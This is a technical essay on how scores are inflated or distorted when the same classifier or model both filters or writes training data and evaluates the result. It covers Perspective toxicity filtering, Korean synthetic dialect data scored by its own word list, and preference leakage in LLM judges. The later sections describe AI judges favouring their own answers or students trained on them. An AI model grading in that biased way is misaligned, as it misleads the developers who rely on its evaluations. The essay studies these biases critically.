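False positives of this kind make a filtered model look worse than it is. Suppose a hypothetical classifier flags 80% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones, and 100 of a model's 1,000 outputs are toxic. The classifier flags 80 of those 100 and 18 of the other 900, so 82% of its flags are correct. Filtering the training data then reduces the toxic outputs to 10 of 1,000. The classifier flags 8 of them and about 20 of the 990 harmless ones, so only 29% of its flags are correct. The number of toxic outputs has fallen by 90%, but the number of flags has fallen by only 71%.

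RealToxicityPrompts strengthens the effect by scoring the worst of 25 continuations. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless continuations at random, a model that wrote nothing toxic would still have a toxicity probability of 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 0.22. The most strictly filtered model scored 0.17 on non-toxic prompts. Real errors cluster on certain prompts, which would lower the 0.22, but it is still hard to know how much of the 0.17 is actual toxicity. Taking the maximum selects for error, just as choosing the best of 20 translations does, but here the error makes the model look worse.

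This reasoning assumes that the model still writes harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags as toxic. A model that had fully learned to avoid whatever the classifier flags would stop writing such text, and the false positives would disappear along with the toxic outputs. The prompts probably prevented that here, since a model prompted with text about a gay couple tends to keep writing about the couple, whatever the filter removed from its training data.

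Errors in the other direction could still inflate the result. If Perspective misses a kind of toxicity, the filter leaves it in the training data, the model may learn it, and the test misses it too. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, wrote 250 short texts to probe this weakness, most of them insulting or threatening without any crude words. Perspective detected only 5% of the toxic ones. It gave the examples of sexual harassment an average score of 21.9%, against 80% from the human raters. But the researchers designed most of the texts to evade detection and did the human rating themselves, so these figures don't show how often Perspective misses toxicity in ordinary text. Welbl and colleagues' human study offers some protection against such misses, because it included low-scoring outputs that Perspective alone would have counted as non-toxic.

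### Costs that did not appear in the toxicity score

Among outputs that scored above 0.5, 4.1% of the unfiltered model's contained the word "gay", compared with 30.2% of the most strictly filtered model's. One of the researchers read 50 of these outputs and judged 34% toxic, 32% false positives and 34% unclear. A developer trying to lower the score further would therefore partly be trying to reduce how often the model mentions gay people.

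The filter also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. LAMBADA tests whether a model can guess the last word of a passage from a story, usually using information from much earlier in the passage. Accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9% with the strictest filter, below the 41.9% of an unfiltered model less than a third the size. Some of the drop may have come from training on less text, or less fiction. The study did not include a model trained on a random 22% of C4, which would have separated the effect of which text was removed from the effect of how much was removed.

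Filtering raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, most on text by and about minorities. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well, but filtering raised the loss more for the women. Sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group before filtering and the largest increase afterward. The unfiltered model already had a higher loss on tweets in African-American English (5.53) than on tweets in White-aligned English (4.77), and filtering widened the gap.

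Perspective rated the African-American English tweets as more toxic, giving 27.9% of them a score above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the others. Welbl and colleagues then used tweets from both groups as prompts. According to Perspective, the model trained with the strictest filter was more likely to produce toxic text after an African-American English prompt than after one of the others, with probabilities of 0.22 and 0.14. Human raters saw no such difference. Their average toxicity ratings for the filtered model were 0.02 for African-American English prompts and 0.04 for the others, with standard errors of 0.03 and 0.04. Before filtering, the ratings were 0.11 and 0.10.

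Perspective's bias thus led it to remove more of the dialect from the training data and to exaggerate the toxicity of the model's replies to the dialect during testing. Perspective scores could not reveal the removal, because they do not measure what a model has failed to learn. The human ratings are also an imperfect standard, because the instructions did not ask raters to consider a speaker's likely race or dialect, and each average came from only 100 texts.

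### Stricter filters and a word list

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney et al., 2023) tested more thresholds on models of similar size, with 1.5 billion parameters. It also used Perspective both to filter the training data and to score outputs. At a threshold of 0.3, the filter kept 61% of C4 and lowered the probability of toxicity on toxic prompts from 84.6% to 55.0%.

They also tested whether the models could recognise toxicity, using four sets of texts whose labels did not come from Perspective. After further training on each task, the filtered model was on average 5.2% worse than the unfiltered one. On the hardest set, the filtered model scored 75.6 and the unfiltered one 84.2, where guessing would score 50. The filtered model was also 2.7% worse on average at question answering, though the researchers note that the smaller amount of training data may explain this.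 The model trained with a reversed filter, which removed the least toxic documents, was best at recognising toxicity. Someone building a moderation tool would want that model, but would reject it if they chose by Perspective's score for generated text.

Longpre and colleagues also tested a filter that did not use Perspective, a list of banned words, which allows a rough check for self-preference. On C4, Perspective scores favoured the Perspective filter. The word list removed 21% of documents and lowered the probability of toxicity on toxic prompts to 74.7%, while a Perspective threshold of 0.5 removed 24% and lowered it to 65.2%. The word list did better on the Pile, a more varied corpus, where it removed 29% of documents and lowered the probability to 76.1%, while the strictest Perspective filter removed 40% and lowered it only to 78.5%.

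The results on the Pile are only weak evidence that Perspective's scores aren't simply biased toward its own filtering choices, because Perspective is also sensitive to banned words. Piedras and colleagues gave it 18 harmless sentences with swear words, such as exclamations of joy at getting a job, and it marked all of them as toxic. A word list and Perspective therefore probably share one of their main criteria, the presence of swear words.

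### Changing the classifier changes the ranking

*IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) used two classifiers to score the same model outputs. The main one was Detoxify, an open-source alternative to Perspective, trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions. One baseline removed training documents that scored above 0.25 on Detoxify and replaced them with clean ones, so the filtered model did not have less data. *IF-GUIDE* describes using the same classifier for filtering and evaluation as a "best-case comparison".

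The second classifier, ToxiGen-RoBERTa, specialises in implicit toxicity, such as stereotypes. The table shows the probability of toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts for models with 1 billion parameters.

| Method | Detoxify | ToxiGen-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.591 | 0.563 |
| Word-list filter | 0.448 | 0.455 |
| Detoxify filter | 0.357 | 0.410 |
| Preference tuning (DPO) | 0.433 | 0.406 |
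| IF-Guide | 0.065 | 0.230 |

Preference tuning trains a finished model on people's choices between pairs of responses. When Detoxify measures toxicity, filtering reduces it by 40% and preference tuning by 27%. With the second classifier, the two methods are practically tied, at 27% for filtering and 28% for preference tuning.

Coalson and colleagues' method, IF-Guide, estimates which training tokens push a model towards toxic text, then penalises the model for learning them. It starts from a set of toxic examples chosen with Detoxify, so Detoxify is again a selecting metric. IF-Guide reduces the probability of toxicity by 89% when measured with Detoxify and by 59% with the other classifier, and it remains the best method in the table on both.

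Inflation may not explain the whole difference. Removing insults and obscenities may do less to reduce stereotypes, in which case both classifiers could be right about what they measure. Human ratings of the same outputs would help separate the two explanations, but the comparison uses only classifiers.

### The end of Perspective and newer filters

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service. Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to a replacement. It says it is closing the service because AI capabilities have evolved and there is less demand for a standalone tool of this kind.

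The shutdown will make older results impossible to repeat. They were already hard to compare because Jigsaw retrained Perspective without version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Pozzobon and colleagues, who rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version and found 49% fewer toxic prompts. The rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 models on a widely used benchmark. Two papers that report Perspective scores may therefore have used noticeably different classifiers. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts as a fixed record, and have asked Jigsaw to release the models and the instructions it gave to annotators.

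Hartmann and colleagues also argue that using Perspective for both filtering and evaluation hides its errors, because models that inherit its biases then score well on it. They present their paper as a position paper and did not measure the size of this effect. Welbl and colleagues' results partly support the argument. The score did not reflect the damage to dialects and minority topics, but false positives on identity terms counted against the filtered model, so the same bias can also worsen a score.

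Developers still filter harmful text out of training data, often with simple tools. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes most filters as rules that remove a small amount of material, such as pages from certain addresses or pages with explicit profanity. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filtering of sexual content and personal data, followed by separate safety training. Its filtering section doesn't name a classifier or show whether the filter and the safety tests use the same one.

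*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) questions whether removing toxic text is the right aim. It varied the share of toxic text in the training data and scored the models' outputs with Perspective. When the models were used as trained, more toxic data made them more toxic, so a test of filtering alone would have favoured the clean data. But when the models were also steered away from toxicity during generation, a model trained on data that was 10% toxic produced less toxic text than one trained on clean data.

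Filtering out dangerous knowledge seems to work better than filtering out toxicity. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained without text related to biological threats lacked that knowledge and were hard to teach it through further training. Earlier studies found that models trained on toxicity-filtered data were sometimes easier to attack, after safety training, than unfiltered ones. *Deep Ignorance* speculates that the results differ because a model needs precise facts to help with a biological weapon but not to be rude. Knowledge is also easier to test independently, because exam questions have right answers and researchers can mark them without the filter's classifier.

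*No Safe Dose* (2026) found that image generators still produced some unsafe pictures when their training data contained none that the safety filter had flagged. The result held when the researchers changed the filter, which makes it less likely that unsafe images missed by the filter were the cause. The paper concludes that the models can combine safe images into unsafe ones. Later fine-tuning on only safe data raised the rate of unsafe pictures in every model, so a test run straight after filtering would overstate the safety of the model that people eventually use.

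## Synthetic dialect data scored with the word list that produced it

The toxicity studies compared a classifier's scores with other measures, but none of them could control how much the filter and the test had in common. A study of Korean dialects published in September 2026 controlled this overlap. It generated training data with rewriting rules, scored the trained models with a list of dialect words, and varied how many of the listed words the rules could produce. The study is closely related to the filtering cases but isn't one of them, because the word list helped construct the training data and didn't filter it.

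The author wanted to know how well synthetic data could replace real dialect data. South Korea's National Information Society Agency offers dialect speech corpora, but its terms restrict redistribution and export. A developer may release a model trained on them but not the training data. Synthetic dialect data would solve this problem if a model could learn as much from it.

### How the rules and the word list work

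Researchers have used rules to imitate dialects before. *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) has 189 rules for turning standard American English into 50 other varieties, and each rule covers a grammatical feature that linguists have documented. A rule always applies if its feature is obligatory in the chosen dialect, but applies 30% of the time if the feature is rare.

The Korean rules replace words and word endings. *Steering LLMs toward Korean Local Speech* (Park, Yu and Kim, 2025) gives a sentence in which the standard *eopseunikka* ("because there aren't") becomes *eosinan* in the dialect of Jeju island, and *gata* ("it seems") becomes *dalma*. The rest of the sentence stays the same. A rule that stores such a pair can make the same change in any standard sentence. The rules in the September study were extracted from labels in the real corpora, so the synthetic sentences are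 new but their dialect forms come from real speech.

The number of forms in the scoring list ranges from 1,991 for the Chungcheong region to 12,790 for Jeju. The scorer searches a model's output for words that match a listed form or have a listed ending. Dialectness measures how much listed dialect the output contains, and region match measures how well the output fits the region requested in the prompt. The study also reports the product of the two. *AL-QASIDA* (Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues, 2024) introduced this score for Arabic dialects, but calculated it with trained classifiers instead of a word list.

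Such lists can mislead even when they have no connection to the training data. *Revisiting Common Assumptions about Arabic Dialects in NLP* (2025) reports that the words in existing Arabic dialect lists are less distinctive than researchers had thought.

### A synthetic dataset that appeared to beat real data

The author fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, on 8,600 real examples and separately on 26,600 synthetic ones, and tested both versions on 1,000 items from five regions. Recovery is the gain from synthetic data as a share of the gain from real data:

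recovery = (synthetic score − original score) ÷ (real-data score − original score)

The original model scored 0.1025 on region match. Real data raised the score to 0.5934, a gain of 0.4909, and synthetic data raised it to 0.6879, a gain of 0.5854. Recovery, the synthetic-data gain divided by the real-data gain, is therefore 0.5854 ÷ 0.4909, or 119.3%.

| Measure | Original model | Synthetic data | Real data | Recovery |
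|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialectness (word list) | 0.0337 | 0.1329 | 0.1412 | 92.3% |
| Region match (word list) | 0.1025 | 0.6879 | 0.5934 | 119.3% |
| Similarity to human dialect sentences (chrF) | 45.19 | 58.97 | 64.21 | 72.4% |
| Comprehension of dialect (chrF) | 50.69 | 69.45 | 80.14 | 63.7% |
| Identifying the region | 24.7% | 74.6% | 79.4% | 91.2% |

By region match, the synthetic data was better than real data at teaching a model to write in the requested dialect. But on chrF, which compared the same outputs with sentences from real speakers, recovery was only 72.4%, even with three times as many synthetic examples as real ones. The model trained on synthetic data also changed fewer characters, 45% as many as people do, compared with 56% for the model trained on real data.

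To investigate the difference, the author listed every form that the rules could produce and removed those forms from the scoring list, which left nothing for any of the five regions. For example, the Jeju rules could produce 13,913 forms, including all 12,790 on the Jeju scoring list.

This favours the synthetic data because people also use dialect words that are not on the list. The author collected dialect forms from a part of the corpora that had contributed nothing to the list. The rules could not produce 32.6% to 51.5% of these forms, depending on the region. A model trained on real speech can learn some of those words, but using them does not raise its score. The synthetic data contains only dialect words from the rules, and most of those are on the list.

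### Withholding a fifth of the words

The complete overlap made the high scores suspect, but it might not have caused them. The author therefore split the list before generating new data. The rules could use 80% of the forms, and the other 20% were only for scoring. The split balanced the two parts by region and by how common the forms were.

At first, a public dictionary bypassed the split between the two parts. The scorer also recognises forms from every region, so a form withheld from one region's rules could return through another's. This happened with 240 words and seven endings. The author banned the withheld words in all regions and removed any training example in which the rules had introduced one. One ending still remained, and 2.78% of the final training sentences contained endings that could trigger the scorer. Such leaks would tend to raise scores on the withheld forms, so they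 probably make the measured drop too small.

The main comparison uses two synthetic datasets of 8,600 examples each, with the same mix of tasks and regions. The author scored both models' dialect using the withheld 20% of the word list. The table shows recovery on each measure.

| Measure | Rules with all forms | Rules without the withheld forms |
|---|---|---|
| Dialectness (withheld forms) | 91.8% | 8.1% |
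| Region match (withheld forms) | 101.9% | 25.6% |
| Comprehension | 64.2% | 67.6% |
| Identifying the region | 71.3% | 73.3% |
| Similarity to human dialect sentences | 67.9% | 70.2% |

Real data raised region match on the withheld forms from 0.028 to 0.235, so the low recovery is not due to a scorer that cannot show improvement on them. The three measures that don't use the word list rose slightly, but by no more than the difference between two runs of the same recipe with different random seeds.

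When the author used the full rules and tripled the synthetic data to 26,600 examples, recovery on the withheld forms rose further, to 109.5% for dialectness and 122.3% for region match. Region identification also improved, from 71.3% to 91.2%, while comprehension stayed at about 64%. The extra data was useful, but the word-list scores are a poor guide to which abilities it improved.

The 8.1% reflects a real weakness, since a model that has not learned a fifth of the listed vocabulary writes poorer dialect. But neither dialectness figure measures the model's overall command of dialect, because the 91.8% covers only words that the rules could teach and the 8.1% only words that they could not, apart from the few leaks.

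### Changing the list and nothing else

The author also measured how recovery varies with the degree of overlap. Metric-construction coverage (MCC) is the share of forms on the scoring list that the rules can produce. With V_eval for the forms on the list and V_construct for the forms the rules can produce,

MCC = |V_eval ∩ V_construct| ÷ |V_eval|

The original scoring list has an MCC of 1 in every region. To make lists with lower values, the author mixed in the newly collected forms that the rules could not produce. The author drew 200 lists at each of five levels, all with 1,168 forms per region, and used them to rescore the same text that the models had already written.

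| MCC | Dialectness gain from real data | Median recovery with synthetic data | Range across the middle 95% of lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0146 | −54.8% | −191.4% to 9.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.0213 | −0.9% | −70.4% to 40.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.0281 | 32.8% | −7.9% to 63.9% |
| 0.75 | 0.0356 | 58.6% | 30.2% to 79.6% |
| 1 | 0.0448 | 84.8% | 73.7% to 96.8% |

Median recovery rises at every step. The ranges for neighbouring levels overlap, but those for levels 0 and 1 do not. The final figure is below the earlier 92.3% because these lists are shorter and only exact matches count, without the endings.

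A recovery of −54.8% means that the model trained on synthetic data used the listed words less than the original model had. Dialectness fell by only about 0.008, but the percentage is large and unstable because it is calculated by dividing by the gain from real data, which was just 0.0146 on those lists. Lists with low overlap avoid the inflation, but these small gains make them worse for distinguishing models.

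They also contain rarer words. A second version of MCC weights each form by its frequency in the benchmark. When the ordinary MCC is 0.5, this version is 0.64, so the forms the rules could produce must have been about 1.8 times as common as the others. Part of the trend in the table may therefore come from rarity rather than overlap. The withholding experiment is better evidence on this point because its split balanced common and rare forms.

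We can also use the table to make a rough estimate of recovery on dialect vocabulary in general. If the rules miss 32.6% to 51.5% of the forms in real speech, a list drawn at random from those forms would have an MCC between about 0.49 and 0.67. Interpolating between the medians gives a recovery of roughly 30% to 50%. This probably understates recovery in everyday use, because it weights rare and common words equally, but it is far below 92.3%.

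### How independent the other measures are

Scoring outputs by their similarity to human sentences has its own bias, because a dialect sentence shares most of its words with the standard version. Park and colleagues asked five models to translate standard Korean into three dialects. Llama-3.1 scored 68.97 on chrF++, largely because it left the standard sentences unchanged, and a dialect classifier recognised only 3% of its outputs as the right dialect. Gemini-1.5 scored 39.50, although the classifier recognised 93% of its outputs as the right dialect.

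This weakens one of the results from the withholding experiment. The study's meaning-preservation score, which rises when a model changes less of the sentence, went from 80.9 with the full rules to 87.4 with the restricted ones, so the second model probably copied more. In the comparison with human sentences, recovery rose from 67.9% to 70.2%, but credit for copying could have hidden a loss of dialect. Robinson and colleagues guarded against this in Arabic by also scoring the untranslated standard text. In many cases, it was closer to the dialect reference than the models' translations were. The same baseline for Korean would show how much of the 72.4% comes from copying.

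The comprehension and identification results do not have this flaw, but they show only whether a model can read dialect, not whether it can write it. They are good evidence that withholding the words did no general damage to the training data.

The 72.4% could also be too low. The benchmark sentences come from the same corpora as the real training data, which helps the model trained on that data, and chrF penalises a valid dialect phrase if the one reference sentence uses another. The author also tested both models on six new sentences, asking for each in all five dialects. The model trained on synthetic data did better at producing different versions for different regions (97% against 77%). For a formal customer-service sentence, the model trained on real data gave the same answer for all five dialects. The author draws no firm conclusion because the test was so small.

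The two main synthetic datasets share only 66.2% of their source sentences, so differences in the remaining third could have affected the comparison, and each dataset had just one training run. Neither problem is likely to explain a drop of 84 points. A separate sample of 8,758 examples, also built without the withheld words, gave almost the same recovery, 8.4% for dialectness and 28.1% for region match. Two runs with different seeds on a larger dataset of this kind differed by less than 3 points on both measures.

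A stronger objection is that no speaker of any of the five dialects judged the outputs. The study shows that the word-list scores depend heavily on the overlap, but without human ratings it can't show how much worse the synthetic model's dialect would seem to the people who speak it.

Ziems and colleagues used their English dialect rules to rewrite the training and test questions for a reading-comprehension task, then asked dialect speakers to correct the test questions. Training on rule-made Indian English raised BERT's score by 4.3 points on the rule-made test but by only 2.8 on the corrected one. For RoBERTa, a related model, the gains were 4.2 and 2.8. About a third of the apparent improvement therefore disappeared on the corrected test. The rules had still produced the first version of those questions, so a test that speakers wrote from scratch might have shown a smaller gain.

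### Splitting the inventory before building the data

Developers can use the same method whenever a test draws on a known list of items. They split the list, generate training data from one part, and test on the other. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) did this for instructions that a short program can check, such as a limit on the number of sentences. The usual benchmark, IFEval, has only 25 types of constraint, and some developers generate training prompts from those same types. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 new types for training and another 58 for a new test, IFBench. An existing model, TÜLU-3-8B, scored 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on IFBench.

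The new constraints were also meant to be harder, so the gap overstates the effect of familiarity. A more controlled experiment kept the 29 new training types and added between 5 and 25 of the IFEval types. Scores on IFEval were highest with all 25, while scores on IFBench depended much less on how many were added.

A split is only useful if it separates the units that determine the score. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a test set whose creators split it from the training data by phrase family. No test row appeared word for word in training, and no family appeared in both sets. But all 114,321 test rows used a phrase that was also in the training data, and that phrase indicated the label. The Korean study contains a milder form of the same mistake, since its author banned whole words but the scorer also responded to suffixes.

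### From constructing data to filtering it

The study's author declines to assign the result to one of Manheim and Garrabrant's variants of Goodhart's law. Regressional Goodhart does not fit because nobody chose sentences for their high word-list scores. Causal Goodhart does not fit either, because the original rules were meant to produce dialect rather than to raise a score, and the author's intervention withheld words to test the metric.

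The mechanism still applies to filtering, because both methods affect the model through its training data, the indirect route that Pombal and colleagues describe. If a developer filtered Korean web text by counting words from the scoring list, the filter would keep sentences with many of those words. The model would then see the words more often than people use them, and its output would score high on the same list.

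The effect would probably be weaker than in the Korean experiment. Sentences written by people also contain dialect words that are not on the list, and a model trained on the filtered text could learn them. The rules in the Korean experiment could produce only the dialect words on their own list, so the 84-point drop is not an estimate of how much filtering with a word list would inflate scores based on that list.

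## Language models graded by the model that supplied their training data

The Korean study could list every word shared by the training data and the scorer. The overlap is much harder to see when a language model supplies the data and also grades the result. Developers often have a strong model write thousands of sample answers, train a smaller model (the student) on them, and use the strong model as the judge. Li and colleagues use the term preference leakage for the extra credit that the judge gives a student for habits learned from the judge or a related model.

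Here the judge writes the training data, whereas a filter selects from existing texts. Most of the direct evidence comes from cases where the judge wrote the data, so it applies only partly to filtering.

### Judges and their own answers

Preference leakage would be easy to explain if judges favoured their own writing, a tendency researchers call self-preference, because a student trained on a judge's answers writes somewhat like the judge. Self-preference is hard to measure because a model that gives its own answers high marks may have written better answers.

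*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared the scores that ten models gave to their own texts and to those of other models. Kimi K2.6 gave its own texts an average of 4.88 and the others 3.79, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gave its own 3.75 and the others 4.65. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the study controlled for quality and for how severely each judge marked. Labelling a text as the judge's own or as another model's did shift the scores.

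*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found the opposite for answers to medical questions. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges ranked them. However, the result depends on the measure. Terra, one of the two GPT judges, scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did on a scale from 0 to 5, but ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers, presumably because it scored all answers strictly and its own slightly less so.

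Ordinary mistakes can also look like self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that judges often misjudge answers to hard questions, whoever wrote them. It therefore compares how often a judge picks its own wrong answer with how often it picks an equally wrong answer from a model of similar ability, and counts only the excess as self-preference.

The evidence on blind self-preference is therefore mixed. The bias may also extend beyond a judge's own text. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of whether judges favour their own model family, cites work in which judges favoured models that behaved like them, and a student trained on a judge's answers behaves like that judge.

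### The experiment and its score

Li and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-flash and LLaMA-3.3-70B, all from 2024, as both generators and judges. Each model answered the same 30,000 prompts from the public dataset UltraFeedback. The researchers then trained two student models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, separately on each set of answers. They started from versions of the students without instruction training, because that training might already have included text from one of the judges.

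Li and colleagues tested the students on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions, and AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 questions with a correction for answer length. In both, a judge compares two answers and picks the better one. They paired, for example, the Mistral trained on GPT-4o's data with the Mistral trained on Gemini's data, and had both GPT-4o and Gemini judge the same answers. Because both judges see the same answers, answer quality can't explain their disagreements.

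The preference leakage score summarises the disagreement. For each student, take the win rate from its own teacher (w₁), the win rate from the other teacher (w₂), and their average (m). The student's relative excess is

(w₁ − m) ÷ m

and the score is the mean of the two students' excesses.

Suppose judge A gives student A a win rate of 60%, and judge B gives the same student 40%. The average is 50%, so the excess is (60 − 50) ÷ 50, or 20%. Student B wins the remaining comparisons, 60% with judge B and 40% with judge A, so its excess is also 20%, and the score is 20%.

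A real case on AlpacaEval 2.0 is similar. GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave the same student 36.8%, so each judge rated its own student higher. The score was 18.4%, almost equal to the 18.3-point gap between the two judges' win rates.

The score matches the gap only when the students are about equally good. If judge A gave student A 30% and judge B gave it 10%, the gap would again be 20 points, but the score would be 31%. Scores for well-matched and badly matched students are therefore not quite comparable, and no score measures the share of a student's gain that is inflation.

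### Which judges favour their students

The table gives the average score over the two benchmarks. Li and colleagues added the Claude pairs in a later experiment.

| Generators and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| LLaMA-3.3 and Gemini-1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini-1.5 and Claude-3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude-3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
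| GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| LLaMA-3.3 and Claude-3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

Every pair that includes Gemini has a clearly positive score. GPT-4o and LLaMA show almost none of the effect, and their scores on Arena-Hard are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

A score near zero can mean either that GPT-4o and LLaMA have no bias towards their students or that they share the same bias. If both write in bullet points and reward them, their students will look alike to either judge, and the judges will agree even if people would rate both students lower. The score can only detect preferences that differ between the two judges. The held-out judge in the email example had the same limitation.

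Li and colleagues repeated their measurements three times with little variation, but rewording the judge's instructions changed the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 28.7% to 38.7% on Arena-Hard and from 18.4% to 16.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Small differences between rows of the table therefore mean little. Smaller students tend to have higher scores, but not always. Among the Qwen-2.5 models, the one with 3 billion parameters had the highest score (35.4%), ahead of the one with 0.5 billion (31.1%).

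The leakage also occurred when the judge had not written the data. Li and colleagues varied how the judge was related to the generator, using the GPT-4o and Gemini pair with Mistral as the student.

| Link between generator and judge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, different prompts | 22.3% |
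| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | 2.8% |

For the two inheritance rows, a Mistral model that had learned from GPT-4o or Gemini wrote training answers for a new Mistral model, which the original teacher then judged. The bias was almost as strong after this extra step. So a developer who trains only on data from a small open model could still get a student that GPT-4o overrates, if the open model had learned from GPT-4o.

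For the family rows, GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-flash generated the training data. The judges were GPT-4-turbo and Gemini-1.5-pro in the same-series test, and GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini-1.0-pro in the older-series test. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to 2.8% to differences in architecture and training data. But the older judges were also weaker. A judge that often picks at random pushes both win rates towards 50%, which shrinks the score whether or not the judge is related to the generator.

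Diluting the generated answers with human-written text or with answers from many other models lowered the score but did not eliminate it. The score rose as the generated answers' share of the mixture increased from 10% to 70%, and the researchers found no threshold below which the effect was absent.

### Writing answers and choosing between them

In the main experiment, the students learned to imitate answers that the judge had written, and the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6%. Li and colleagues also tested preference tuning (DPO), which is much closer to filtering. They showed each generator two answers to a prompt, asked which was better, and trained the student on those choices. The score fell to 5.2%, with 7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0.

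How this applies to filtering depends on where the two answers came from. Li and colleagues say they sampled two responses for each UltraFeedback instruction, but they do not state outright where they got them. The dataset already contains four answers to each prompt, drawn from a pool of seventeen models that includes GPT-4, Bard and Llama-2-70B-chat, according to Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*. The two answers most likely came from that pool. If so, GPT-4o and Gemini contributed judgments to the training data but none of its text, as a filter would.

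On that reading, a judge passes on its preferences less strongly by choosing between answers than by writing them. This is plausible, because the style of a judge that writes 30,000 answers affects every sentence, while a judge that chooses can only pass on differences that the candidates already have. Two judges will also often choose the same answer. If GPT-4o and Gemini agreed on three quarters of the pairs, three quarters of their students' training data would be identical.

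However, the experiments differed in more than who wrote the answers. The students in the preference-tuning experiment had first learned from human-written conversations, while the others had started from raw pretrained models. The training method was also different, and Li and colleagues attribute the lower score to it, citing earlier evidence that learning from pairs leads to less memorisation than direct imitation. If preference tuning changed the students less, the two students would give similar answers, which alone would lower the score.

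A real filter can also be much more selective than a choice between two answers. If scores are normally distributed, the better of two answers averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. That is about a third of the 1.755 for the top tenth in the email example, where inflation grew in proportion to that figure. Preference tuning partly makes up for its weaker selection by also training the student away from the rejected answer, so a result from one setting can't be simply converted into an estimate for the other.

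The 5.2% is thus evidence that a judge's choices alone can slightly raise the scores it later gives a student trained on them. It does not estimate how much filtering inflates scores, especially because it leaves out every preference that GPT-4o and Gemini share. A closer test would train one student on each judge's chosen answers by plain imitation and have both judges grade both students.

### What the judges respond to

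Li and colleagues tested whether the judges could recognize answers from their own students. When judging one answer at a time, their accuracy was between 41.0% and 53.2%, no better than chance. When choosing between two answers, GPT-4o was correct 52.0% of the time, Gemini 44.2%, and LLaMA 29.8%. LLaMA's score is far enough below chance to suggest that it detected some difference between the answers but misattributed them.

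A BERT classifier could still tell the students' answers apart. It correctly identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, where guessing would give about 33%. Unlike the judges, it had been trained on labelled examples. The result shows that each teacher leaves recognisable traces in its student's answers, but not that the judge scores answers higher because of them.

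Li and colleagues got better evidence of that by having another model, Qwen-3-8B, rewrite the students' answers to neutralise one kind of surface feature while keeping the meaning. Gemini-1.5 was no longer available as a judge, so they used Gemini-2.0 instead.

| Answers judged | GPT and Gemini | LLaMA and Gemini | GPT and LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 18.8% | 2.3% |
| Style neutralised | 9.0% | 14.6% | 3.3% |
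| Format neutralised | 9.8% | 14.5% | 1.9% |
| Wording neutralised | 11.2% | 18.2% | 2.4% |

Neutralising the style roughly halved the score for GPT and Gemini, so much of their disagreement was over how the answers were written. The reductions for the three features add up to 22.5 points for this pair, more than the 17.5 that could be removed, so the features can't be as separate as their labels imply. Any rewrite by Qwen probably makes the two students sound more alike, whichever feature it targets. A control in which Qwen paraphrased the answers without targeting any feature would measure how much of the drop comes from paraphrasing alone.

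For LLaMA and Gemini, most of the score remained after every rewrite. Either the rewriting missed the relevant features or the judges disagreed about substance, such as which points an answer should cover. Leakage also varied with the type of question. It was lowest for mathematics questions, which have definite answers, and higher for writing and programming.

### Comparing the judges with people

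The leakage score compares judges only with each other, so it can't be used to determine which judge is wrong. GPT-4o gave its Mistral student 55.1%, and Gemini gave the same student 36.8%. If people had given it 46%, each judge would be biased by about 9 points. If people had given it 36.8%, the whole gap would come from GPT-4o's bias. Neither judge may be wrong if one teacher writes and rewards brief answers, the other writes and rewards detailed ones, and readers are evenly divided between the two styles.

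Li and colleagues ran a small human check in which three annotators compared the students' answers to 100 questions from AlpacaEval 2.0 and decided each comparison by majority vote. Measured against these votes, Gemini was strongly biased towards its own students, GPT-4o less so, and LLaMA the least. This fits the table of pairs, where the scores with Gemini are high and those with LLaMA are mostly low. But a win rate based on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the check is better evidence for the ranking than for the size of each bias. The researchers also used human-labelled comparisons to test ways of correcting a judge, and calibration helped somewhat.

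One study's evidence from public leaderboards is weak. It compared models' ranks on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a version of GPT-4 was the judge, with their ranks on LMArena, where people vote. Three Vicuna models, which were trained on users' conversations with ChatGPT, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher with the GPT-4 judge, or four places in total, in a list of 41. GPT-4 itself ranked one place higher. Judging whether 1.33 places is unusual would require knowing the typical shift for models trained without OpenAI data.

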